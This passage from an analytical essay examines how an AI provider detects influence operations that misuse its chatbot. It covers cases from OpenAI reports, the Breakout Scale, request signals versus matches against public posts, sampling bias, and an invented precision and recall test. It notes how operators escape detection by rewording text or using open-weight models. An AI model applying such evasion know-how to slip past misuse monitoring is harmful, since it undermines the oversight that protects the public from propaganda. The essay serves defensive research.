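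Dark Clark also spread fake recordings. One, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May, featured a supposed employee of the state water company claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*. The denial shows that the recording got officials' attention but, again, doesn't identify who made it. The operators had used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, and OpenAI found some of this material online, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. If a script entered the log before the recording circulated, a transcript of the recording could connect it to the log far better than a boast in a progress report could.

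Text matching would have been little help with Dark Clark's fake think tank, the Social Research Center, because most of its original content was produced by researchers it hired in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the center because their reports to superiors discussed salaries, hiring and firing. The requests were better evidence here of who worked together than any comparison of texts could have been.

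The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines. An investigator who knows a byline can search for it and find articles even if an editor has completely rewritten them. However, the model may not have written every article under that byline.

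Bogus Bylines also generated comments in English and Persian. Those OpenAI found typically had likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators' internal reports used what OpenAI called a deceptive calculation of their impact. An operator can inflate such figures with its own accounts. If each of the seven Marlow accounts likes the other six comments, the operator can report 42 likes even if no resident took part.

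### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence operations on the six-level Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo proposed it in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020), before he became principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team. The scale uses information that outsiders can observe and verify as soon as a post goes up, because outsiders rarely know what the operators were trying to achieve. Generation logs contain none of this information, so a provider can't rate an operation until it has found the public activity.

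The lower categories count platforms and communities, as *The Breakout Scale* defines them, and the higher ones depend on who picks the material up:

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Cases that OpenAI put there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Tech and Tariffs |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The comments from Bogus Bylines |
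| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food, at the top end |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Trolling Stone and No Bell, both at the low end, and the articles from Bogus Bylines |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians, repeat it or respond to it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence | None of these cases |

Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports the two ratings for Bogus Bylines. The operators were fairly good at placing articles but bad at getting attention for comments. A single rating would have hidden this difference, so it helps to rate each part of a campaign separately.

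A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. Trolling Stone's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts typically had fewer than ten engagements. It is in Category 4 because some Argentine news sites published its articles. Fish Food is one category lower, despite the tweet with over 150,000 views, because OpenAI didn't see mainstream news outlets amplify its content. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

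The top ratings depend on attribution as well as spread. Dark Clark is in Category 5 because politicians responded to its activity. If the operators had only claimed credit for somebody else's school event, the Polish politician's response to that event would not count toward the rating.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral and works less well for others. The Marlow comments might not need to go viral. If the operator wants to influence one council member who reads the local newspaper's Facebook page, seven comments with 30 views could be a complete success, but the operation would still be in Category 1.

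### What requests can do without a match

A provider can act on a request before there is anything to match. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and in the Data Center Bandwagon case it refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. Refusal keeps the provider's model from contributing the text, but it doesn't always stop the operation. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead anyway.

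A provider usually can't match a post until people may already have read it. The Bogus Bylines articles that OpenAI identified ran from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of its report. If the provider waits for a match in the Marlow case, it can ban the user only after the first comment has appeared, whereas refusing the request on 1 March would force the user to get the seven comments elsewhere. That early refusal would also turn away the novelist.

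Some harmful uses never produce a public post. In a case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", users probably based in China drafted emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. They claimed to represent a Hong Kong company but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is more typical of the mainland, and mostly worked during mainland business hours. OpenAI couldn't determine whether they had sent the emails. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes the same problem with a letter to a US senator about a nomination. Searching social media wouldn't have helped in either case. An email provider might have been able to tell whether the messages were sent, but only with access to private mail.

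Internal documents can also describe an operation in more detail than its posts do. The users behind Sneer Review, another Chinese operation, had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run it. They also generated both posts and the replies to those posts, so the log contained both sides of the fake conversations. Still, OpenAI needed the public posts to check whether the review was true, and it reported that the accounts' behaviour closely matched the procedures in the document.

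Request-only signals also have a practical advantage, because the provider can examine its own records even if a platform refuses to cooperate, deletes the posts or hides them from public search. Strong request signals may be enough to ban a ChatGPT account, but they are rarely enough for action against Facebook accounts, since Facebook needs to know which accounts to look at.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

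All of these cases come from operations that somebody caught. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR (via KJZZ) that Dark Clark's operators were caught partly because they used AI as a shortcut. Operators who write their own progress reports, or generate them with an open-weight model, would leave OpenAI much less to find.

The way investigators search also affects which cases they find. Suppose 50 operations copy text exactly and 50 reword it. If a search catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, it finds 45 operations that copy and 5 that reword. Operations that copy would then make up 90% of known cases but only half of all operations. The many exact matches in OpenAI's reports could therefore mean that operators rarely edit the text, or that investigators rarely find the ones who do.

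It is just as hard to infer a trend from the ratings. None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report rated above Category 2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*, whereas Dark Clark reached Category 5 in October 2026. Influence operations may have become more effective, but OpenAI may also have become better at finding the effective ones. Dark Clark's success also owed a lot to hired researchers and planted news stories, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of its work.

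Published cases contain even less information about false alarms, because the February and June 2026 reports describe users whom OpenAI banned. To judge how much matching improves decisions, readers would also need to know about legitimate users, such as novelists and campaign offices, who looked suspicious until a search for matching posts cleared them, or who lost their accounts because nobody searched.

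### A test that would measure the gain

Platform data could improve both precision and recall (the share of all operators that a method flags). A test could measure both on the same users, with and without matches.

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 users, of whom 100 are influence operators. The results might look like this invented example:

| Method | Users flagged | Operators among them | Precision | Recall |
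|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests alone | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% |
| Requests, with a match required | 72 | 54 | 75% | 54% |
| Requests with a match required, plus users found through platform leads | 92 | 70 | 76% | 70% |

Requiring a match clears most of the innocent users but also misses six operators, perhaps because they posted in private groups. Leads from platforms more than offset this loss by identifying operators whose requests looked ordinary. A test that used matches only to confirm existing suspicions would miss this second benefit.

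The hardest part is deciding who the real operators are. If reviewers count someone as an operator because the text matched, the method that uses matching will look good by definition. Reviewers should instead rely on separate evidence, such as the platform's login and payment records, and shouldn't know which method flagged each user. Even then, they would remain unsure about some users, particularly those who never posted.

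The sample also has to include users whom nobody suspects, or the test can't measure recall. Since operators are rare, the provider could review its 1,000 most suspicious users and a random 1% of the rest, counting each operator found in the random group as 100. But then finding three operators in that group instead of two would raise the estimated total by 100, so the group would have to be large. Reviewing it would mean reading the chats of many people who have done nothing wrong.

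A method that takes less work estimates the total number of operations from those the provider and a platform discovered independently. Suppose the provider found 40 operations that used its model, the platform found 30, and 12 are on both lists. The provider caught 12 of the platform's 30, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all operations, there are about 40/0.4 = 100 in total. Together the two companies know of 58, so they have missed about 42.

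The calculation would have to exclude cases like No Bell, where one company tipped off the other, because they inflate the overlap. Careless operators would also inflate it, since both companies find them more easily, so the true number of missed operations would be higher than 42.
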